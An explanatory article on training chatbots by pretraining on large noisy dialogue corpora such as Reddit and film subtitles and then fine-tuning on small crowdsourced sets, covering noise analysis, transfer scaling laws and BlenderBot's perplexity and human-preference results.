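# Pretraining conversational models on large noisy dialogue data and fine-tuning them on small clean data

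## The two training stages and the two kinds of dialogue data

A conversational model is a neural network that takes in a conversation so far and produces the next turn. It needs a very large number of examples of people talking to be able to talk about anything, and good examples to talk well, but few collections offer both. Most conversations are private, so the large collections come from public sources such as Reddit, film subtitles and Twitter. The good collections are small because someone had to pay people to have the conversations.

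From about 2015, researchers trained models on a large, noisy collection of conversations (the source corpus), then trained them further on a small, carefully collected set (the clean corpus). The first stage is called pretraining and the second is called fine-tuning. A pretrained-only model is one that researchers test without fine-tuning.

### How a model learns to reply

The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A training example consists of a context *x*, meaning the conversation up to some point, and the reply *y* that a person gave. At each position in the reply the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the context and on the reply tokens before that position. Training then shifts the model's weights so that the tokens the person used become more probable. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes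 for building an open-domain chatbot*, the paper behind Facebook's BlenderBot, write the quantity to minimise for one example as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where θ stands for the weights, *y*ₜ for the *t*-th token of the reply and |*y*| for the number of tokens in it. This is the negative log likelihood. A token that the model thought likely adds almost nothing to the sum, and a token that it thought nearly impossible adds a lot. The formula has no term for whether the reply is true, polite or even an answer to *x*. Whatever stands in the reply slot is the target.

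The same method works for longer conversations. In *DialoGPT*, a Microsoft paper, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) join all the turns into one text and train the model to predict each turn after the first from the turns before it. A thread of ten comments therefore supplies nine replies to learn from.

The usual automatic score for such a model is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token on real text that the model has not trained on:

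$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(\text{token}_n \mid \text{preceding text})\right)$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a reply probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as for a model that guesses evenly among four tokens at every step. Lower perplexity is better, but scores are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary, because different vocabularies split the text into different tokens. BlenderBot's smallest version scored 25.6 on held-out Reddit comments with a vocabulary of 55,000 tokens, and a larger version scored 13.3 with a vocabulary of 8,000. Roller and colleagues warn against comparing the two scores. Perplexity also has a weakness specific to conversation, because a message may have dozens of good replies but the score depends only on the one that somebody happened to write.

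Both stages can use the same loss, but they differ in their data, the length of training and the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. The 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot had 200,000 pretraining updates of about 500,000 reply tokens each, or nearly two passes over its Reddit corpus. Roller and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.0002 for pretraining and peak rates between 0.000001 and 0.00001, at least twenty times smaller, for fine-tuning.

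### What is in a source corpus

Reddit users comment on a post and on each other's comments, so a discussion forms a tree. Zhang and colleagues treated each path from root to leaf as one conversation, and after filtering they had 147 million conversations totaling 1.8 billion words. BlenderBot's corpus is larger, with 1.5 billion comments, each paired with the thread above it.

The standard subtitle collection is OpenSubtitles. *The Gutenberg Dialogue Dataset* (Csaky and Recski, 2020) lists one version at 320 million utterances, while most of the crowdsourced two-person datasets in its comparison have 100,000 to 150,000. Such counts vary widely with the release and the filtering. *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2016) used 60 to 70 million subtitle lines and, separately, 24.7 million three-turn exchanges from six months of Twitter.

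Subtitle data contains many mispaired replies, which are training examples in which the reply does not answer the context. The usual method treats each subtitle line as one person's turn and the next line as the answer to it. When the film cuts to another scene, this method pairs the last line of the old scene with the first line of the new one. In *Filtering Noisy Dialogue Corpora by Connectivity and Content Relatedness*, Akama, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) had people rate pairs of consecutive lines from OpenSubtitles. In one of the bad pairs, "You're gonna get us assimilated" is followed by "Switch to a garlic shampoo." The raters found only half of the pairs acceptable as dialogue and over a quarter clearly unacceptable.

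Subtitles do not mark who is speaking, so two consecutive lines may belong to one person. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Dialogue Generation* (2020) concedes that the assumption that each line is a new turn often fails, but notes that researchers had still trained working models on it. For testing, it uses film scripts, which name the speaker of each line. Subtitles also do not mark where a conversation starts or stops, so the "history" of a reply is the last few lines, even if they belong to a different conversation.

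These boundaries are hard to recover even from better material. Csaky and Recski extracted 14.8 million utterances from out-of-copyright books, using quotation marks, paragraph breaks and the distance between speeches as cues. Of 100 sampled utterance pairs, 89 had no errors, but only 16 of 50 sampled whole dialogues had none. They counted talk among three or more people as an error, though they thought it was still useful for training.

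Reddit does record who wrote each comment, but it is a flawed source of two-person dialogue. As Csaky and Recski note, its threads almost always have more than two speakers, and everyday chit-chat is less common because everyone is discussing the same post. A chain of seven comments may have seven authors with different jobs and opinions. Pooling many speakers also leads to inconsistent answers from models trained on Twitter. When Li and colleagues asked one such model where it lived, in three different wordings, it answered Los Angeles, Madrid and England.

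Some of the text is not conversation. Roller and colleagues filtered their Reddit data with nine rules, dropping a comment and all replies below it if, for instance, it came from a known bot, contained a web address, or had been deleted by a user or moderator. They still described the remaining data as noisy. Twitter data also contains hashtags, heavy abbreviation and remarks that make sense only to someone who knows the day's news, according to *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015).

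Dull replies are an unusual defect because each one may be a good answer. "I don't know" fits almost any question, and a model that learns this will say it constantly. Zhang and colleagues removed replies consisting almost entirely of very common three-word sequences, which made up about 1 percent of their data. Csaky and Recski blame dull output on missing boundaries in the subtitles, and cite a model that answered a question about kinds of tea with "sure."

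Dull replies probably come partly from how a system chooses what to say, and not only from the data. Serban and colleagues (2015), in *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models*, found that their model gave mostly generic replies when they searched for the single most probable one. When they drew replies at random from the same model's probabilities, the replies were varied and often stayed on topic.

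The noisy data also contains toxic and private content. Zhang and colleagues used a large blocklist of offensive phrases and left out whole sections of Reddit, but their model still occasionally produced toxic output, so they withheld the code for generating replies. None of BlenderBot's nine rules targets offensive language or personal details. People write about their own lives on these sites, and the 2015 survey of corpora lists a collection of posts from Reddit's domestic abuse forums. Replies can also reveal personal traits indirectly. Li and colleagues' model learned a numerical profile for each of 74,003 Twitter users from their replies alone, and the profiles grouped people by traits such as age and country of residence.

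These defects should affect training in different ways. A scene cut pairs a line with a more or less arbitrary reply, so the errors have little in common for a model to learn. Hostile replies, however, tend to follow hostile messages. They are systematic noise, unwanted content that depends on the context in a regular way, and a model can lower its training loss by reproducing them.

### The clean corpora

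BlenderBot's second stage used four sets of conversations between paid crowdworkers, who had explicit instructions to avoid toxic and biased language.

| Clean corpus | Utterances | What the two people did |
|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 | 140,000 | Got to know each other, each playing a character from a few written sentences |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 50,000 | One described an emotional situation, the other listened and responded with empathy |
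| Wizard of Wikipedia | 194,000 | Discussed one of 1,250 topics in depth, with the help of text retrieved from Wikipedia |
| Blended Skill Talk | 76,000 | Chatted while one of them could pick replies suggested by bots trained on the other three sets |

Each of the first three sets targets one skill (an engaging personality, empathy, or knowledge), and the fourth mixes all three. The four clean sets hold 460,000 utterances in total, about one for every 3,300 of the 1.5 billion noisy Reddit comments.

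"Clean" here means that two people took turns and answered each other, not that they sounded natural. In a sample conversation that Roller and colleagues print from Blended Skill Talk, a worker whose character has green eyes and cat-eye glasses mentions both in a chat about video games and football. Other crowdsourced datasets are less natural still. In an undergraduate thesis, *Framework for Automatic Generation of Large-scale Dialogue Data from Online Forums*, Huryn (2022) found that many Topical-Chat workers simply recited the facts they had been given to draw on. Three separate conversations about Shakespeare all mention that he lived at the same time as Pocahontas.

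### From subtitles to BlenderBot, and since

In an early example of the full procedure, Serban and colleagues (2015) pretrained a recurrent network, the standard design of the time, on 5.5 million question-and-answer pairs from film subtitles. They then fine-tuned it on MovieTriples, a set of 196,308 three-turn exchanges from film scripts. Perplexity on unseen scripts fell from 36.59 without pretraining to 27.14 with it. Using only the word representations from a model trained on 100 billion words of news reduced it to 33.95. A simpler network gained nearly as much from the subtitles, so pretraining mattered more than the new architecture the paper tested. The pretrained version of the main network was also larger, so the subtitles may not account for the whole drop.

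Li and colleagues used the same two-stage training a year later. They wanted a model that could speak as particular television characters, but they had only 69,565 turns from the scripts of *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*, too few to train an open-domain model. So they first trained it for ten passes over OpenSubtitles, then for about five over the scripts.

Reddit came into use more slowly. The 2015 survey called it an interesting candidate for this sort of transfer because of its size, and reported that nobody had yet tried it for dialogue. DialoGPT combined Reddit data with a transformer, the network design that had by then displaced recurrent ones. Its best-known versions start from GPT-2, which OpenAI had already trained on general web text, and continue training on Reddit. Zhang and colleagues released DialoGPT for others to fine-tune, so the published model is pretrained only.

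BlenderBot added the second stage, fine-tuning on clean data, at scale in 2020, and human judges preferred it to earlier chatbots. In 2022, Huryn called the two-stage approach the status quo.

Current assistants are trained in more stages, and forum conversation is only part of the data for the first. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for a family of open models: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, training on a further 100 billion tokens of selected material, an extension to long documents, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. The supervised step most resembles BlenderBot's second stage, but it is larger. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses most of the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million examples for this step, about 302,000 of them from WildChat, a collection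 of conversations between people and ChatGPT. Reddit supplies 11.9 percent of the pretraining tokens for the small research models in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), alongside web pages, news, books and Wikipedia. Forum text can also appear in curated data: *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) includes 1.26 billion tokens of selected Stack Exchange questions and answers in the pool for its second stage. The change from noisy to clean data is now gradual. In the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), web text falls from 70 percent of the planned mix at the start of pretraining to about 10 percent at the end, and examples in the format of fine-tuning data are added before pretraining ends.

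## Why a noisy corpus can still teach a model to converse

There are two arguments for pretraining on a noisy corpus. The first is that errors unrelated to the context weaken what the model learns about conversation without replacing it. This is true of mispaired replies but not of systematic noise. The second is that a large corpus teaches the model so much about language that it needs far less clean data afterwards. Experiments support this well, though much of the evidence comes from tasks simpler than conversation.

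### What a model learns from mispaired replies

Suppose that a share *e* of the replies in the source corpus are mispaired, and that each of these is in effect a random draw from all the replies in the corpus. Write *p*(*y*|*x*) for the probability that a person gives reply *y* in context *x*, and *p*(*y*) for how common the reply is overall, whatever the context. Among all the training examples with context *x*, the replies then occur in the proportions

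$$q(y \mid x) = (1-e)\,p(y \mid x) + e\,p(y)$$

The average training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data. A large enough model with enough data would therefore learn *q*, a mixture of the true replies and the context-free ones.

Take the message "My dog died yesterday", and pretend that only three replies exist, with invented probabilities.

| Reply | True probability | Context-free probability | Learned at *e* = 0.3 |
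|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.426 |
| A question | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.264 |
| "ok" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.310 |

Sympathy is still the most likely reply, even though nearly a third of the training pairs are wrong. It is also 21 times as likely here as in the corpus at large, so the model has clearly learned something about how people reply to news of a dog's death. As the share of wrong pairs, *e*, increases, "ok" becomes more likely than the question at about 0.24 and more likely than sympathy at about 0.39, where 0.6(1 − *e*) + 0.02*e* equals 0.1(1 − *e*) + 0.8*e*.

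The effect on context is easy to state exactly. The mispaired term is the same for every context, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

$$q(y \mid x) - q(y \mid x') = (1-e)\,\big[\,p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x')\,\big]$$

If a fraction *e* of the replies are mispaired, every difference that the context makes shrinks by the same factor, 1 − *e*, but none disappears or changes direction unless all the replies are mispaired. Smaller differences take more data to detect. By the usual rule for sampling error, the model needs roughly 1/(1 − *e*)² times as much, or about twice as much at *e* = 0.3. A source corpus thousands of times larger than the clean one, as BlenderBot's was, can easily supply the extra data.

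Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, in effect tested this formula on translation, where quality is easier to score. They shuffled a growing share of 5.8 million English–German sentence pairs so that the two halves no longer matched, and measured the results with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. The score fell from 27.2 with no shuffling to 24.4, 21.1 and 17.2 with 25, 50 and 75 percent of the pairs shuffled, so a model trained with three of every four pairs wrong still kept over 60 percent of the original score. When they shuffled every pair, the score fell to 0.02.

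Mispaired examples are less of a problem in translation than in conversation. In translation they are spread thinly over millions of German sentences, none common enough to compete with the right translation of a given English sentence. In conversation a few replies are very common, so the mispaired examples are concentrated on those replies.

### Dull replies

Mispairing moves probability away from replies that fit the message and towards replies that are common everywhere, such as "ok" and "I don't know". Akama and colleagues collected ratings that make an *e* between 0.25 and 0.5 plausible for subtitles. That range includes the point at which "ok" becomes the most probable reply in the invented example, though the point would vary between real messages.

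Noise is only part of the explanation, because a model trained on a clean corpus would also produce dull replies. People can word sympathy or a question in many ways, but they say "ok" in one. If the 0.6 for sympathy splits evenly among seven wordings and the 0.3 for a question among four, each wording gets less than 0.09, so "ok" at 0.10 is the most likely single reply even with no mispairing. At *e* = 0.3, "ok" is already the most likely if sympathy has two wordings and the question only one. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) also attributes dull output to the similarity of dull replies and the variety of interesting ones.

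Wei and colleagues had this second cause in mind when they shuffled translations to imitate the fact that one message has many good replies. The shuffling made their translation model duller. Its words became more common, and its output shrank from 98.9 percent of the length of the human translations to 92.6 percent with three-quarters of the translations shuffled and 74.0 percent with all of them shuffled. Their dialogue model, trained on film conversations, wrote replies 81.3 percent as long as the human ones. The experiment cannot separate the two causes, because the model has no way to distinguish a random wrong partner from a surprising but valid one.

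The better replies are often in the model, but they rank too low for it to choose them. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a network on 20 million subtitle pairs and asked it "How old are you?" The top answer was "I don't know", with an average log-likelihood of −0.79. "Twenty-five" was further down the list at −1.64. They proposed choosing the reply that maximises

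$$\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p(y)$$

where λ sets how heavily to penalise replies that are common regardless of context.

With λ = 1 this score removes the effect of random mispairing on the ranking. Dividing the mixture by *p*(*y*) gives

$$\frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y)} = (1-e)\,\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)} + e$$

which puts the replies in the same order whatever *e* is, as long as it is below 1. In the example at *e* = 0.3, sympathy scores 21.3, the question 1.5 and "ok" 0.4.

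In real models, the full penalty also lowers the scores of ordinary fluent wording. Li and colleagues got ungrammatical replies from it, so they penalised only the first few words. On subtitles, this raised the proportion of distinct two-word sequences in the output almost fivefold and increased BLEU from 1.28 to 1.74. They changed only how the system chose its replies, not the trained reply model, so the model must already have learned a good deal about which replies belong to which messages, despite the noise in its subtitles.

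### Noise that depends on the context

All of this assumes that the bad replies have nothing to do with the context. If a share *s* of replies instead follow some unwanted pattern *h*(*y*|*x*), as when people answer hostility with hostility, the model learns

$$q(y \mid x) = (1-s)\,p(y \mid x) + s\,h(y \mid x)$$

The unwanted term now differs from context to context and does not cancel. More data of the same kind does not help, because it only makes the model's estimate of *h* more accurate.

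The clearest comparison of random and systematic noise comes from translation research. In *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) added bad sentence pairs to a good German–English corpus, one type at a time.

| Noise added to the clean corpus | BLEU when it equals 5% of the clean corpus | BLEU when it equals 100% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 27.2 |
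| Randomly mismatched sentences | 26.5 | 25.3 |
| German sentences "translated" as themselves | 17.6 | 3.2 |

In a translation experiment with German input, a small set of copied sentences in the training data did five times as much damage as a set of mismatched ones twenty times larger. A network can learn copying as a rule from the input, but mismatched sentences contain no such rule. When the copied pairs equalled 20 percent of the clean corpus, 60 percent of the model's translations were unchanged German input.

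The mismatched sentences also did less harm in Khayrallah and Koehn's experiment than in the shuffling experiment by Wei and colleagues. With half of the pairs wrong, Khayrallah and Koehn's model lost 1.9 points, while Wei and colleagues' model lost 6.1. The translation directions and networks differ, but one likely reason is that shuffling destroys good pairs, while adding bad pairs keeps the good ones.

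Copying is so damaging partly because all the unwanted probability goes to a single output. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) calculates the effect for a model that fits its data perfectly. If 1 percent of the training translations are copies, and a sentence has more than 100 equally likely valid translations, the copy is the most probable output. A conversational message can easily have more than 100 good replies, so a rare type of reply in the source corpus could dominate a chatbot's output if its wording varies little enough and the system always picks the most likely reply.

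Random tokens in pretraining data do much less harm than their quantity suggests. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) mixed runs of random tokens into 8 billion tokens of web text and trained GPT-2-sized models on it. With 20 percent noise, the loss on clean text rose by only about 1 percent. Average accuracy on four text classification tasks was 71.3 percent, compared with 71.2 percent for the model trained without noise. Ru and colleagues argue that random tokens never begin like ordinary text, so the model can tell the two apart and its predictions for ordinary text hardly change.

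The 1 percent figure does not apply to mispaired replies. Both the context and the reply are ordinary text, so the model has no sign of the mismatch until the reply begins. The mismatch probably does most of its damage in the first few words. After that, the earlier words of the reply help predict the later ones whether or not the pair matches, and the model can still learn grammar from a mispaired reply.

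The formulas also describe the best-fitting model, which training may not reach. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) inserted random tokens throughout ordinary documents and counted how often training became unstable. When the noise was drawn from five tokens, using common or rare tokens made almost no difference. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) tests training on synthetic sequences before pretraining as a remedy. Models trained this way handled both artificial noise and naturally noisy web text better, and the benefit grew with the amount of noise. Their attention to links between corrupted tokens gradually decreased.

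### How much clean data pretraining replaces

Surviving the noise is only half of the argument. The first stage also has to save enough clean data to be worth its cost, and Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, found a way to measure the saving. They pretrained a model on English text and fine-tuned it on *D*<sub>F</sub> characters of Python code. Then they worked out how much Python a model of the same size would need, without pretraining, to reach the same loss. The amount beyond *D*<sub>F</sub> is the effective data transferred, *D*<sub>T</sub>, and it fitted a simple formula:

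$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

*N* is the number of parameters, excluding those for the vocabulary and word positions. For transfer from English text to Python, *k* is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives

$$D_T = 19{,}000 \times 300{,}000^{0.18} \times 40{,}000{,}000^{0.38} \approx 142 \text{ million characters}$$

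Pretraining on English thus helped the model as much as training on about 475 times the Python in the fine-tuning set would have. The paper's illustration of this case gives about 1,000 times, so the formula is accurate only to about an order of magnitude.

The multiplier falls as target data grows, dropping to about 72 when the Python set increases from 300,000 to 3 million characters. It rises with model size, and Hernandez and colleagues found that making the model ten times larger helped about as much as making the fine-tuning set a hundred times larger. When they enlarged the model but kept the Python set small, models trained from scratch stopped improving, while pretrained ones kept getting better. This helps explain how a chatbot with billions of parameters can make use of a few hundred thousand clean utterances.

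Pretraining transfers more when its data is closer to the target data. When half of the pretraining data was code in languages other than Python, *k* rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. For the same 40-million-parameter model, pretraining is then equivalent to adding about 1,800 times the fine-tuning data, nearly four times the figure for pretraining on English alone.

Pretraining can also hurt performance. The formula applies only while target data is scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues define as at most a tenth of what the model would need to get within 1 percent of its best possible loss. Their 1-million-parameter models did better trained from scratch than pretrained when they had more than 100 million characters of Python. Small pretrained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model of their size could use. The researchers call this ossification, meaning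 that the weights settle during pretraining and no longer adapt well. Better tuning might have prevented it, and larger models may behave differently. The risk looks small for a chatbot like BlenderBot, because its clean corpora probably hold only a few tens of millions of characters and its networks are far larger than the models that ossified.

Hernandez and colleagues fitted these constants to English and Python, and nothing suggests the same values hold for Reddit and crowdworkers' chat. Reddit is presumably closer to crowdworkers' chat than English prose is to Python, which would favour more transfer. But their English data was not full of mispaired text. They also measured loss, and a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean better conversation.

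Later work has changed the form of the law and applied it elsewhere. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) drops equivalent data and predicts test loss directly from the number of pretraining steps and the amount of fine-tuning data. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses equivalent data to decide how much of each kind of example to put into a fine-tuning set. *ATLAS* (2025) covers multilingual models and gives each main source language a separate rate at which its text counts towards the target language.

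### Whether the source has to be conversation

If closeness matters, Reddit should prepare a model for dialogue better than an encyclopedia does, even though Reddit is messier. Humeau, Shuster and colleagues (2019) made the most careful comparison in *Poly-encoders*. They trained two networks with the same design as BERT, a Google language model widely used at the time, one on 150 million examples from Wikipedia and books and the other on 174 million from Reddit. They then fine-tuned both on three dialogue tasks in which the model picks the real next reply from a list that also includes random ones.

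| Task | Replies to choose from | Wikipedia and books | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 (crowdworkers' chat) | 20 | 84.9% | 87.9% |
| DSTC7 (technical support chat) | 100 | 65.3% | 71.7% |
| Ubuntu V2 (technical support chat) | 10 | 83.1% | 86.5% |

These scores come from the most accurate of the three designs, which reads the context and a candidate reply together. Pretraining on Reddit instead of Wikipedia and books removed about a fifth of the errors on each task, and it also gave better results with the two faster designs. The network pretrained on Wikipedia and books scored close to the original BERT, so a poor training run is unlikely to explain the gap.

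During pretraining, the Reddit network learned to distinguish real next comments from random ones, which is almost exactly the task in the three tests. The other network learned to do the same with consecutive sentences from books and articles. Some of Reddit's advantage may therefore come from the similarity between its pretraining task and the tests, and a model that writes its own replies might gain less.

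Mazaré, Humeau and colleagues (2018) had already shown, in *Training Millions of Personalized Dialogue Agents*, that the two stages together work much better than either alone. They tested models on PERSONA-CHAT, the crowdsourced dataset behind ConvAI2, again with 20 candidate replies. A model trained only on PERSONA-CHAT chose the correct reply 42.1 percent of the time. One trained only on Reddit managed 25.6 percent, not far above the 20.7 percent of simple keyword matching. One trained on Reddit and then on PERSONA-CHAT reached 60.7 percent. The comparison is a little uneven, because they had to shrink the network trained only on PERSONA-CHAT to stop it from memorising the small dataset. They also pretrained only on Reddit, so the result is stronger evidence for pretraining in general than for pretraining on conversation.

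In *Training Neural Response Selection for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, Henderson, Vulić and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with 727 million Reddit comment–reply pairs and five other domains of very different sizes. Each score is the percentage of times the model chose the correct response from 100 candidates.

| Target domain | Target training pairs | Target data only | Reddit only | Reddit, then target |
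|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film and TV subtitles | 283.7 million | 29.0 | 19.1 | 30.6 |
| Ubuntu technical chat | 4.0 million | 6.2 | 9.6 | 38.7 |
| Amazon product questions | 3.3 million | 83.3 | 61.4 | 84.2 |
| Banking questions | 10,395 | 88.3 | 27.3 | 94.8 |
| Lifestyle and travel forum | 9,680 | 7.5 | 46.0 | 52.5 |

Pretraining and fine-tuning together beat either stage alone in every domain. The gain over training on target data alone is 45 points with 9,680 forum pairs and under 2 points with 284 million subtitle pairs, as the transfer formula would predict. Ubuntu is the exception to this pattern, with a gain of 32.5 points despite having 4 million pairs. But the model trained on Ubuntu alone scored far below keyword matching's 27.5, so that training run may have gone badly.

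Henderson and colleagues also tested BERT, which scored well below their Reddit model in all five domains. The comparison was unequal, however, because they retrained the whole Reddit model but adapted BERT only with a simple linear layer.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021) tested Reddit pretraining in *Pretraining the Noisy Channel Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, using models that write replies for tasks such as booking restaurants and trains. On MultiWOZ, a standard set of such dialogues, pretraining on Reddit raised the overall score of a 114-million-parameter model from 83.0 to 92.2. The share of dialogues in which the system gave every detail the user asked for rose from 54.7 to 69.2 percent. Scores kept rising with more Reddit pretraining, up to 400,000 steps and 102 million comment threads, and the pretrained models needed fewer fine-tuning dialogues to do well. Because more steps meant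 both more training and more data, the rise in scores does not show which of the two helped.

Liu and colleagues compared pretraining on Reddit with no pretraining, but their results table also allows a rough comparison with pretraining on general web text. It includes SOLOIST, which starts from the web-trained GPT-2 and then trains on the same two sets of booking dialogues that Liu and colleagues used as a second stage after Reddit. SOLOIST scored 95.7 on MultiWOZ, against 96.1 for their standard model with both stages. On a smaller restaurant dataset, SOLOIST led 116.4 to 113.8. The systems differ in other ways, but a large advantage for conversation over general web text should have been visible in these scores.

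*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) supports matching the source to the task for language models in general, and reports that the best amount of filtering changes predictably with the scale of training. But matching can go too far. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) trained a 135-million-parameter model only on conversations from CHILDES, a collection of transcripts of children talking with adults, and found that this was not enough to make the model communicative. The training data had only 10 million words, so the result leaves open what a model could learn from conversation alone at the scale of Reddit.

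## What fine-tuning on clean dialogue improves

Fine-tuning on a small clean corpus makes a model's replies more sensible and much more specific, and human judges prefer the result. In two of the experiments below, it also improved most measures of quality more than making the model several times larger did. The size of the benefit is hard to interpret because most of the tests resemble the clean corpus, and none of the researchers had a model pretrained on an equally large clean corpus for comparison.

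### BlenderBot before and after fine-tuning

Roller and colleagues used nine rules to filter BlenderBot's Reddit comments. They removed deleted comments, comments from bots, comments with links, comments from forums known not to be in English, and comments that began with a character outside the basic Latin set. They also removed comments that were shorter than 5 characters, longer than 128 tokens, over 2,048 characters with no spaces, or more than seven levels deep in a thread. A program can apply all nine rules without checking the message a comment replies to, so a mispaired or dull reply of ordinary length stays in the data. They trained the smallest model, with 90 million parameters, on a less filtered version.

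The largest model, with 9.4 billion parameters, had as many pretraining updates as the 2.7-billion-parameter model, but at a lower peak learning rate of 0.000115. The 2.7-billion-parameter model had not converged when pretraining stopped. Roller and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on all four clean datasets together, at much lower learning rates, until training converged. They measured perplexity on held-out conversations from each dataset before and after fine-tuning.

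| Clean corpus | 2.7B, pretrained only | 2.7B, fine-tuned | 9.4B, pretrained only | 9.4B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 | 15.70 | 8.74 | 15.02 | 8.36 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 13.73 | 8.78 | 12.88 | 8.61 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 11.06 | 8.32 | 10.41 | 7.81 |
| Blended Skill Talk | 14.36 | 10.08 | 13.50 | 9.57 |
| Average | 13.71 | 8.98 | 12.95 | 8.59 |

Fine-tuning cut average perplexity by about a third in each model. In the 90-million-parameter model, it fell from 20.51 to 13.76. On ConvAI2, the typical probability that the 2.7-billion-parameter model assigned to the next token of a real reply rose from 6.4 to 11.4 percent.

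Fine-tuning lowered perplexity much more than adding parameters did. Without fine-tuning, the 9.4-billion-parameter model's average perplexity was only 0.76 lower than the 2.7-billion-parameter model's. Fine-tuning the smaller model lowered its average by 4.73, and it then beat the pretrained-only larger model on every dataset. These two models share a vocabulary, so their perplexities are comparable, but the 90-million-parameter model uses a different vocabulary, so its perplexity can't be compared directly with theirs.

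### What the perplexity gain measures

The test conversations came from the same four collections as the fine-tuning data, so a lower score means the model got better at predicting what paid crowdworkers write under those collections' instructions. That improvement reflects both conversational skill and familiarity with the format.

The differences between the datasets suggest that format matters. For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, perplexity fell by 44 percent on ConvAI2 but only 25 percent on Empathetic Dialogues. In ConvAI2, the model is given a few sentences about its character before the conversation starts. Reddit threads contain no such sentences, so a model that has only been pretrained has not been trained to base replies on them. Empathetic Dialogues had the lowest perplexity before fine-tuning, presumably because Reddit users also describe their troubles and respond to other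 people's.

The fall in perplexity also doesn't measure the damage done by Reddit's noise. If the same network had been pretrained on 1.5 billion flawless conversations of another kind, such as phone calls between colleagues, fine-tuning would still have lowered its perplexity on crowdworkers' chat, because that chat would differ from its pretraining data. To isolate the effect of noise, researchers would have to pretrain one model on noisy data and another on an equal amount of clean data, then fine-tune both in the same way. Roller and colleagues had no such second model, and their clean sets were far too small to train one.

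### What human judges preferred

A model can predict crowdworkers' words well and still be tedious to talk to, so Roller and colleagues relied mainly on human comparisons. Crowdworkers first held 100 conversations with each model, starting each one with "Hi!" and continuing for at least 14 turns. Judges then read two whole conversations side by side, one from each model, and answered "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" The measure of engagingness is how often judges chose each model.

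Asking judges to choose between two conversations, instead of marking each out of five, avoids the problem that some judges are generous and others harsh. It also lets researchers reuse old conversations. Roller and colleagues could compare BlenderBot with Meena, a Google chatbot of 2.6 billion parameters, because Meena's conversation logs were public even though the model was not. However, the judges only read the conversations, and they may not prefer the one that a participant would enjoy most.

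Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, used this method to compare the fine-tuned 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot with its pretrained-only version. Judges preferred the fine-tuned model in 61% of comparisons, a statistically significant difference. The fine-tuned model was also flagged less often in ordinary conversation.

Xu and colleagues also used F1 to measure how closely the models' replies matched the human replies in ConvAI2. F1 combines the share of the model's words that appear in the human reply with the share of the human's words that appear in the model's. It rose from 0.127 to 0.182 with fine-tuning. Like perplexity, it measures similarity to one of the clean datasets.

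Reply length mattered at least as much as the training data. BlenderBot uses beam search, building ten likely replies in parallel and keeping the most probable. This method favours short replies, so Roller and colleagues tried forbidding the token that ends a reply until the reply had reached a minimum length. They tested this on the fine-tuned 2.7-billion-parameter model by having it play both sides of the conversation.

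| Minimum length in tokens | Judges preferring the minimum | Judges preferring no minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 48% |
| 10 | 68% | 32% |
| 20 | 83% | 17% |
| 40 | 82% | 18% |

They settled on 20. This raised the model's average reply length in conversations with people from 9.5 tokens to 21.3, compared with 18.0 when two people talked to each other. The people talking to the model also wrote more, 16.3 tokens per turn instead of 11.3.

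Fine-tuning and longer replies worked much better together than either did alone. The next table shows the share of judges who preferred each version of the 2.7-billion-parameter model to Meena, and the share who preferred it to a person talking with another person.

| Version | Preferred to Meena | Preferred to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only, 20-token minimum | 53% | 36% |
| Fine-tuned, no minimum | 50% | 21% |
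| Fine-tuned, 20-token minimum | 75% | 49% |

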